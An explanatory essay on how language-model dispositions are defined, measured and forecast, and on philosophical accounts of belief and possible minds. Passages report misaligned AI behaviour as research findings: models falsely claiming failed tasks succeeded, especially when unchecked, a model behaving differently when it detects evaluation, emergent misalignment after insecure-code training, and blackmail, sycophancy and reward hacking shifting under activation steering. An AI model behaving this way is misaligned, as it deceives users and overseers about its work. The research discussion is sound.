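# Predicting and interpreting the internal dispositions of large language models

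## What a disposition of a language model is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do AI agents, which operate software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The people who build and use these systems see only a small sample of their behavior. To rely on a model in a new situation, they need some idea of its dispositions, which are what it would tend to do in a given situation, whether or not anyone has tested it there.

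A model develops these tendencies through training on trillions of words and a shorter round of correction. Programmers don't write them in line by line, and people discover them afterwards.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text from books, web pages, code and forum threads. They give the model the start of a document and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

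Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why a model can learn so much from predicting text. To predict the rest of a worked multiplication, it needs something like the method of multiplication, and to predict the next post in a forum dispute, it needs some model of the people arguing. The predictions can still be false, because a high probability means that a text is typical, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and plenty of typical text is wrong.

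A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer writes a mock transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant, inserts the user's question, and lets the model continue where the assistant's reply should start. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 version that began with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, so that a helpful reply was the most likely continuation. Today's assistants still complete transcripts, but developers have added post-training, a second phase in which they adjust the weights again until the replies they prefer become the probable ones.

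The Allen Institute for AI has published its full training recipe, which most companies keep private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage, beginning with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Post-training had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce good answers. In preference tuning, it received pairs of answers, and training raised the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers, a checker scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The gap in volume of text is much wider, since post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of what came before (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).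 Anthropic adds a step in which the model trains on synthetic documents that fit the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

### From context to behaviour

When someone uses the finished model, its weights stay fixed but the context varies. The context is all the text the model is given, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the conversation so far, and any files or search results. The model turns the context into activations, which are long lists of numbers computed layer by layer, and uses the last of these to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context. This process repeats until the reply is complete.

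The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps, by the chain rule that *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) sets out. For a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ in a context x:

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks whether a software test passed, and it did not. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "No" as the first token and 0.1 to "Yes", one reply in ten starts with the wrong answer, and the model generates the rest of that reply conditioned on "Yes".

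A behaviour, in these terms, is a set of replies. "Admits that the test failed" covers thousands of wordings, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers estimate it by running the same prompt many times and counting the replies that show the behaviour. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes this method, which works even for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers.

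### The definition and its neighbours

A disposition of a language model is the conditional probability of a behaviour given a situation, P(behaviour | situation), over a class of situations wider than those anyone has tested. For example, a model might claim success 3% of the time when a task has failed and the user asks about it. This rate depends on which situations the class includes and how much weight each one gets, so anyone who reports a single rate has chosen those weights, perhaps without noticing.

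Philosophers arrived at much the same idea by thinking about glass and sugar. In the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to occur. A glass can be fragile though nothing has ever struck it. But a fragile glass in packing material would not break if struck, so is it still disposed to break? One answer is to write the packing into the condition: the glass is disposed to break when struck unpacked. That answer suits language models well, because a system prompt is just more context. A model that is rude without its system prompt and polite with it has both tendencies, each under its own condition. (Whether it also believes or wants anything is a separate dispute.)

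A single output is one draw from the model's distribution of outputs. If a behaviour has a true rate of 10%, there is about a 12% chance that it never appears in 20 runs. A screenshot of one shocking reply does not show whether the model replies that way half the time or one time in a million.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses different formulas for capabilities and dispositions, which it calls propensities. For a capability, it uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, θ is the level of the propensity, each task has a lower and an upper limit, and the probability of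 success is, up to a scaling factor, σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ)). A model can therefore fail by having too much of a propensity or too little. The paper's example is a choice among $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a model that is too risk-averse or not risk-averse enough can miss it even if its arithmetic is correct. Which propensities matter also varies by task, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds that some are completely irrelevant to a given task.

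A model's disposition includes how it responds to a system prompt, but the prompt itself is part of the situation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a dozen models with no system prompt and then with seven prompts that ranged by degrees from one extreme of a trait to the other. With no prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, near the reckless end of a scale from −3 to +3. Its scores still followed the prompts closely (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Nemotron hardly responded to prompts about introversion (a correlation of 0.12).

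A trait word such as "honest" covers many conditions at once, much as "fragile" doesn't specify whether a glass has to survive striking, twisting or shaking. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used separate tasks for epistemic honesty and self-reflective honesty, and found that models' self-reported conscientiousness was significantly associated with the first and their self-reported agreeableness with the second. Developers often use trait words to describe a goal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists honesty among the company's aims for Claude, and also contains a warning that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

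### Prediction, interpretation and influence

Someone who studies a disposition may want to predict the behaviour, interpret the internal state that produces it, or influence it. They can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve models did certain things, such as dropping a correct answer under pressure, across the conditions of nine evaluations. They also predicted each model's rates by averaging the rates of the other models. These predictions correlated with the actual rates at +0.53, the best result among fifteen methods. They could make them without running the model, looking inside it or changing it.

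Researchers can often change a model's dispositions without being able to predict the change. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, after which it expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved answers also raised the rate of bad answers to related questions in all four models. Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions after training on aligned privacy data. With the graded system prompts of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, researchers could shift a tendency and predict the direction of the shift, but without explaining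 what changed inside the model.

Interpretation needs the most careful evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, and find that it works well even though the model makes no use of that property. Intervening on the activations gives better evidence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers located activation patterns for emotion concepts and altered them while the model ran. The rates of blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) changed. Researchers therefore usually need some influence over a model to support an interpretation of it. An interpretation alone is not enough to forecast behavior. If a state akin to desperation raises the rate of cheating, a forecast for next month also depends on how often the model's tasks will bring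 that state about. Nor does an interpretation give everyone influence over the model, since a customer who reaches it through a website can read about the state but cannot alter it.

### Two models with the same test results

The table gives invented numbers for two models, A and B, that sometimes claim a task succeeded when it failed. Testers have tried the first three situations thousands of times and have never tried the last.

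| Situation in which the task failed | Share of real use | False claims, model A | False claims, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding job, user runs the code at once | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Web search that found nothing | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Spreadsheet job with a missing file | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Overnight job whose output nobody will check | 5% | 4% | 60% |

In real use, A makes the false claim 2.3% of the time and B 5.1% (the sum of each rate multiplied by its share). More tests in the first three situations will not tell them apart, because every possible result is as probable from B as from A. A tester who starts out 90% confident that her model is A should still be 90% confident after any number of these tests. They estimate only three entries in the model's column, but its disposition includes every entry.

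She might draw prompts at random and hope that some involve the overnight jobs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the odds for this kind of problem, using the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and is then driven in a snowy region. If the situation makes up a fraction ε of the test prompts, then m random prompts include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. If ε is one in 10,000, a thousand prompts give her about a 10% chance, and she needs about 30,000 to reach 95%.

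Srivastava also proves that no method of estimating harm in real use from m such tests can guarantee an average error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the situation's share of real use and L is the extra harm that the worse model does there. For A and B, this lower bound is about 0.6 percentage points, while the difference between them is 2.8 points.

These are worst cases. Testing can still distinguish A from B, but it is hard to know which situations to test. A tester who suspects that unattended jobs are different can write twenty of them in an afternoon. Across those twenty jobs, B would make about twelve false claims and A about one.

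Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general result that test records can at best narrow a model down to a set of models that would all have produced the same records, and that those models can differ without limit elsewhere. The paper includes a real example, a version of Llama-3.2-3B that complied perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of an evaluation but diverged when prompts conveyed the same thing without those signs.

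Such models also arise by accident. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the same task. The copies scored similarly on the standard test but generalised very differently beyond it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found models that looked fine on standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. A training mix with only 5% insecure code was enough to produce this behaviour, and even a request to format the answer as a Python string could trigger it. Forecasting what a model will do in an untested situation therefore requires something besides its past outputs, such as a reason to think the new situation resembles the old ones, or knowledge of how the developers trained the model.

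### How to score a forecast

A forecaster might predict that, when the user pushes back, a model will abandon a correct answer 5%, 10% and 30% of the time in three school subjects. The true rates might turn out to be 10%, 20% and 60%.

The usual first measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. Her correlation is +1 because each forecast is exactly half the true figure. But her forecasts are too low, with a mean absolute error (the average size of her misses) of 15 percentage points and a signed bias (the average of forecast minus outcome) of −15. A rival who forecast 30% for every subject would have no bias and a mean absolute error of 20 points, but those forecasts wouldn't show which subject carries the risk. Blandfort and Pawar give a constant forecast like that a correlation score of zero.

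Calibration means getting the level of the predictions right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the behaviour occurs in about a fifth of the cases to which she gave 20%, and likewise for her other probabilities. Good correlation with poor calibration is enough for deciding where to test next, but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

The true rates also can only be estimated. An estimate of a 10% rate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured data would fall short of +1. Blandfort and Pawar calculate the best correlation possible given this noise for each model and evaluation, and exclude cases where the behaviour hardly varies.

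A forecast can also score well without using any information about the model being predicted, so methods need to be compared with a baseline forecast that uses none. One such baseline is the average of the other models, and its score varies widely between evaluations. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, it scored +0.89 on reward hacking and −0.09 on one evaluation of whether agents keep to a policy. A method that scored +0.5 would be well below the baseline on reward hacking but well above it on the policy evaluation.

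Researchers can use other baselines to measure how much a given kind of information adds. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues forecast whether a model would answer each question correctly, first using only the abilities the question demands, then adding the propensities it calls on. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the forecaster had not trained on the benchmark, and by a statistically negligible 0.0015 when it had.

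## When it is right to say a model believes or wants something

People usually predict what someone will do by working out what she believes and wants, rather than relying only on her past behaviour. If a woman believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, they expect her to take an umbrella. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. If language models had such attitudes, a forecaster could use them to predict how the models would behave in untested situations.

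A system's attitude toward a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a system that represents an earthquake. The system might believe that an earthquake has happened, or it might have an earthquake as its goal.

The main accounts of belief disagree about inconsistent systems. Suppose a user asks a model which element is two places to the right of manganese on the periodic table, and it correctly answers cobalt. She then asks which element manganese is two places to the left of, and it answers iron. The model gives this pair of answers in nearly every run. Does it believe that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese?

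Some sceptics argue from such failures that models don't have minds, an argument that *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the robustness strategy. Chalmers replies that people give plenty of wrong answers too, and that a model with a stable wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. That reply doesn't settle the cobalt case, where the answer depends on the wording.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

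In 1949, Gilbert Ryle described belief in terms of dispositions. On such accounts, to believe something is to be prone to agree with it, to rely on it in making plans, and to show surprise if it turns out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives two standard objections. First, how a person acts when she believes it is raining depends on her other beliefs and desires (she may like getting wet), so no list of outward behaviours defines the belief by itself. Second, some beliefs hardly show in behaviour, like that of a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong.

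Eric Schwitzgebel's version adds inner dispositions to the list, such as a tendency to feel surprise or to draw a conclusion silently. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he compares believing something to being an extravert. An extravert's brain produces her sociable tendencies, but the tendencies are what make her an extravert.

Conscious feelings are hard to establish in a language model, so Schwitzgebel defines a substitute, belief\*, that leaves them out. A model has the belief\* that P if it:

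- consistently affirms P when someone asks about it directly
- often brings P in where it is relevant to something else
- rarely denies P, denies what plainly follows from it, or professes ignorance
- commonly draws the conclusions that P supports when they matter to its answer
- keeps these tendencies unless it meets new evidence.

A tester can check all of this from outputs if she varies the questions enough. The cobalt model fails because it affirms a claim in one wording and denies it in the other. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a question about manganese. In one reply, the model named iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and settled on cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time probably had no belief\* about where these elements are in the periodic table, though they plausibly had one about the capital of France.

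Schwitzgebel doesn't think every case needs a yes or a no. His example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if they were not. He calls this in-between believing, because it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. The same goes for the cobalt model, and a forecaster loses little by not deciding either way. From the description "cobalt under one wording, iron under the other", she knows what to expect from those two wordings, though not why, or what a third would produce. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's changes to the dispositional account fail to rescue it, and they dispute its supposed advantage in handling in-between cases.

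### Belief as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett describes three stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, she applies the laws of physics, for example to predict a diver's path through the air. In the design stance, she assumes that the system's parts do their job, and so predicts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. In the intentional stance, she attributes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to act rationally on them. For Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing it captures, simply and fairly accurately, a pattern in complex behaviour that the other stances miss. He accepts that a good enough chess computer would meet this standard.

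The evidence here is how well each stance predicts the model's answers. Someone who attributes the cobalt belief to the model predicts that it will answer "cobalt" to both wordings, and is wrong about one. Someone who takes the design stance might suspect that models recall a fact best in the direction their training texts usually state it, and so expect trouble with the reversed question. The design stance predicts better on this question, even if the intentional stance does better on most others.

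Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language and has to work out, from behaviour alone, what the speaker means, believes and wants, all together. This is called radical interpretation, and Davidson held that a being has beliefs if it could succeed in principle. His interpreter could also suppose that the cobalt model means something unusual by its words, and test this by asking about other elements. If its answers to "two places to the left of" are always one place short, she can translate the phrase as "one place to the left of", and the contradiction disappears. If the contradiction arises only with manganese, she has to attribute confused beliefs to the model. Dennett and Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

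Roughly, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. A coding agent that deletes a failing test may want the tests to pass and believe that nobody will check, or it may want working code and believe that the test is faulty. To tell which, an interpreter needs to see what the agent does in another situation, such as one where the test is clearly sound.

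In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about a person, including facts about the brain. Chalmers notes that nobody knows all of this about a human being, but that researchers come close with an AI system because they can read its weights and activations.

### Belief as an inner representation

Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an inner state that carries the content and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor took these states to be sentences in an internal language of thought. Fred Dretske looked for states whose function is to track the world, like the magnets that guide some marine bacteria away from oxygen-rich surface water, though he thought that full belief also required learning and many such systems working together. If an alien behaved exactly like a human, a dispositionalist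 would grant it beliefs, but a representationalist would first need to know whether it had the right inner states.

Evidence that a language model believes or wants something has to come from inside the model. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes that could identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they edited the activations to change a piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which showed that it used this information to choose its moves.

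*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an inner state should meet to count as belief-like. As Zare summarises them, the state should influence the output and be coherent, which includes staying consistent when the wording changes. Readings of the state should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer, and one method of reading should work across subjects.

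Whether the cobalt model has the belief therefore depends on its inner state. If that state switches from cobalt to iron when the wording changes, the model fails on coherence. If it stays at cobalt under both wordings, and altering it alters the answers, there is a good case that the model has the belief and that something goes wrong between the inner state and the output. Two models with identical answers could get different verdicts, which neither Davidson nor Dennett would allow.

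A model's internals can be messy. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact.

### What Chalmers thinks people are talking to

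Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a program that would take in the computational facts about an AI system and list its attitudes over time. For a system playing chess, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move.

He expects this to take decades. Standard probes need known truths to train on and separate training for each proposition, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into recognisable features, are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. Models that reason in writing already produce sentences, but these often misstate the reasons for an answer.

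None of this requires a model to have a mind. In some sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal for it, and Chalmers would let a log include attitudes of that kind. His later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as believing it. This is the interpreters' test without their claim that passing it amounts to belief. Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

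In the same paper, Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. He settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far as its memory. He rules out the weights, because they compute nothing until hardware runs them, and any particular machine, because a service can move a conversation between machines. He also rules out a virtual copy of one model, because a company can switch models in mid-conversation without seeming to end the interlocutor.

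In the cobalt case, then, if the user asks her two questions in separate conversations, two quasi-agents answer, and neither contradicts itself. The problem arises only if she asks both in one conversation.

Congdon objects that telling a model to play a villain can immediately reverse its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than states of mind. An interpreter could include the instruction in the disposition's condition, as with the glass in packing material. But a belief that lasts for only one prompt is little help in predicting what the model will do under another.

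Murray Shanahan warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words like "believes" and "thinks" make the systems seem more human than they are. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), he considers the idea that conversational agents are only playing a role. If so, "it believes the answer is cobalt" is true in the same way as "Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer". The belief fits the part, and the answer "iron" is a slip in the performance. Attributing beliefs to a model can still help predict what it will say, because a character usually speaks in line with its beliefs.

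### An experiment on belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the question into a statistical test. If a model believes something, a single number for the strength of that belief should account for its answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result.

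Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of those came in sets of three, and the prompts within each set should lead to the same choice. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least a third, the second stated that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not.

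Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case a hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For each decision j:

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z), with βⱼ > 0

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Together, α and β determine how high the belief must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and β determines how sharp the switch is. Because β is positive, a higher belief never makes "yes" less likely. Some such restriction is essential because, without limits on its use, a single number could encode any behaviour.

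After fitting the statistical model on part of the data, they tested it on new cases by inferring z from the probability answers to predict the decisions, then inferring z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number improved the predictions almost not at all. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

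Wording still affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described the action as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models the paper compares on this point. Smolin and Wilder still credit the weaker models with degrees of belief, because the models' answers under each framing rose and fell with the same z. A tester could apply the same reasoning to the cobalt model by asking it about many elements. If its answers to the reversed questions are worse but still track its answers to the original questions, both sets of answers probably draw on a shared belief that the wording distorts.

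The experiment is also relevant to Chalmers's threads. Two of the models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then gave five probability estimates after each piece. For a typical case, about half the variation in a model's estimates came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. So copies of one model with the same evidence can reach different beliefs as they reason. The experiment is less informative about desires, because the prompts mostly told the models what to aim for.

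### From prediction to justification

Results like these invite a short argument:

1. Ascribing a belief or desire to a system is justified if it predicts the system's behaviour well.
2. Ascribing beliefs to capable language models predicts their behaviour well.
3. So ascribing beliefs to capable language models is justified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Representationalists reject premise 1, since behaviour might be predictable without any inner state that has the right content. Schwitzgebel could accept premise 1 for belief\*, but for full belief he also asks about consciousness. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

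Premise 1 is also too generous. "It wants the room at 70 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior very well, but so does "it turns the heating on below 70". Dennett excludes such cases by requiring that the other stances miss the pattern. The premise is more plausible if it requires the ascription to predict better than methods that ascribe no beliefs or desires.

Premise 2 then needs a comparison with a good baseline, which is its weakest point. Smolin and Wilder's figure for explained variance measures improvement over a constant forecast, the average answer to each prompt, which is easy to beat. A risk score based on age and diabetes would probably also rise and fall with a model's answers about kidney disease, even though it describes the patient, not the model. The average of other models' answers might also predict them well, as it did for Blandfort and Pawar.

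Smolin and Wilder have a partial answer. Their predictions carried over to framings and domains they had left out of the fitting, which an ordinary statistical predictor would struggle to match. They also found that other answers generally predicted a model's answer better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case. A patient's risk score is identical in both comparisons, so it can't explain the difference. A sceptic can reply that the model was merely staying consistent with text it had just written, though an interpretationist may see that consistency as one way for a language model to hold a belief.

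Even if we could predict a model's behavior well from what other models say, that wouldn't show that the model lacks the belief we ascribe to it. Anyone can predict from what other people say that a stranger believes Paris is the capital of France, and she does still believe it. The informative cases are those where models disagree. Suppose eight models put the chance that a Werewolf player is guilty at 20%, and a ninth puts it at 70%. The average of the eight predicts that the ninth will spare the player, while its own stated belief predicts that it will vote to eliminate them. Its votes over many such cases would show whether ascribing beliefs to it improves on the predictions made from the other models.

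## The range of ways a mind could be organised

People, who all have roughly the same kind of brain, can predict each other well by attributing beliefs and desires. A language model has a very different structure, and a forecaster needs to know how much that matters. Philosophers took up a more general version of this question decades before chatbots, when they tried to describe all possible kinds of mind.

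### Maps of possible minds

In 1984, the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to the summary in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman proposed that researchers survey what different "behaving systems" can do, then explain those abilities by the virtual machines inside them. (A virtual machine exists as running software, as a word processor does, whatever hardware it runs on.) Sloman did not want to draw a single line between minds and everything else, and he expected gaps rather than a smooth scale from less mind to more.

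*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Shanahan also suggests that features which occur together in humans could occur separately in other minds, as in a machine that understands its surroundings but feels no emotion. That possibility complicates forecasting, because people constantly infer one trait from another. For example, someone who can explain long division can nearly always do it, but this might not hold for a mind with a different structure.

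In the 1990s, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of niches, meaning the sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. Swifts and bats both catch insects in flight, the swift by sight and the bat by echo. An observer who knows only what a system has to do therefore doesn't yet know how it does it, or where it will fail. (Fog troubles the swift more.)

Daniel Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) sorts minds by how they find out what to do. Darwinian creatures act as their genes determine, and natural selection removes those that act badly. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat whatever brought a reward. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of the world, and Gregorian creatures also borrow tools for thinking from their culture, especially words. An observer can predict a purely Skinnerian creature mostly from its history of rewards, but that history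 isn't enough to predict a creature that can plan. A language model doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. Reinforcement learning shaped it through rewards, it can work through a plan in writing before it acts, and it learned from words before anything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, drew a much larger map in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into one tiny dot. Minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people surround the dot, followed by whatever such minds could grow into, and then by everything else. He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program. Since a program is a string of binary digits, it corresponds to a whole number, so one could in principle list all possible minds in order.

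In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) plots minds by human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, in a diagram he describes as purely rhetorical. Only human-likeness bears on how a mind is organised. He considers chatbots more exotic than bees, octopuses or cats because those animals have bodies and share an ancestry with people. But chatbots talk more like people than those animals do, and a single axis can't show both this similarity and the differences in body and ancestry.

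### From variety to unpredictability

These maps suggest an argument that people will be bad at predicting AI systems:

1. The space of possible minds is vast, and human minds fill a tiny part of it.
2. A system produced by training need not lie near that part.
3. People's skill at reading minds is tuned to human minds.
4. So people should expect to misread trained systems.

The size of the space of possible minds matters less to forecasters than it seems to, because they usually ask about one model or a handful. It is still a good reason to distrust anyone who says what every intelligent system would do. Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, and notes that any claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false.

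Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds gives even less reason to expect surprises. Copying a mind whose favourite number is 7 and changing that number to 8, then 9, and so on would produce infinitely many minds, but anyone who could predict one of them could predict nearly everything about the rest. The potential for surprise depends on how much variety there is among the minds that developers are likely to produce, and counting possible programs doesn't measure that. Yudkowsky himself advises people to study how a particular mind's makeup causes what it does, which he would have little reason to recommend if he were pessimistic about prediction.

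One objection to the claim that a trained system need not lie near humans is that language models learn from human text, which should narrow the region they end up in. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes evidence for this narrowing. Researchers had three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each character. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as demon and nomad. Adding this direction to the activations of base models brought out helpful human types, so at least part of this structure was there before post-training.

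However, the researchers chose those characters and gave them ordinary names, so their study could hardly have found a character that people have no word for. The study also concerns the roles a model plays, and the machinery that produces those roles may be less familiar. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan describes the behaviour as very human-like on the surface and what goes on underneath as "radically exotic".

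Even a human-like model can be hard to predict. In one case of emergent misalignment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, then asked whom it would invite to dinner, and it named Hitler. Hitler is a familiar human villain, unlike the stranger minds on Yudkowsky's map. Yet researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, when one of them asked a model trained on insecure code about its own alignment. Training on human text may keep a model's character human-like without letting researchers predict which character will emerge.

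Yudkowsky thinks people misread other minds because they imagine what they themselves would do in the other mind's place. People do this, but they can learn to do better. A parent who has no wish to eat crayons can still predict that a toddler will eat them. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who spent ten years following octopuses and learned to recognise what look like stress and playfulness in an animal built very differently from him.

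Yampolskiy proposes that one mind understands how another functions if it can accurately predict the other's output, and that two minds able to predict each other perfectly would be identical. The second claim doesn't follow, because two friends can each know what the other will order even if one always has tea and the other always has coffee. He also argues that some minds have more possible states than a human mind does, so no human could ever fully understand them. That may be true, but people know what happens when they press "save" on a laptop without tracking every state of its memory. Statistical forecasts, such as predicting that a model will behave like the average of other models, don't rely on empathy.

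So the argument doesn't show that models are unpredictable in general, but a narrower version of it holds. Shanahan holds that treating a machine like a person causes trouble when it creates false expectations. People who say a thermostat "thinks it's too cold" don't expect to discuss the weather with it, but saying "ChatGPT thinks Alcaraz won Wimbledon" does lead people to expect a conversation about tennis, and they will get one. Because so many of these expectations are right, people have little warning when one is wrong. They are most likely to misread a model where it talks like a person but works differently.

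### How a language model differs from a person

A company can run one model in many conversations at once. In the film *Her*, an AI called Samantha reveals she is holding 8,316 other conversations, and she evidently knows about all of them. Existing chatbots are less integrated, as Shanahan points out, because the instances serving different users have no access to one another's memories. But the instances share weights and therefore weaknesses, so a prompt that reliably fools the model will fool it in every conversation where someone tries it, whereas a trick that fools one human employee may not fool another.

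By default, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A user who corrects a mistake on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday may well get the same mistake again, even if the model promised to remember. Some services save notes and insert them into later conversations, and developers may eventually train on Monday's conversation.

There is much more continuity within a conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results in the key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B makes a prediction at the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 cached links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens).

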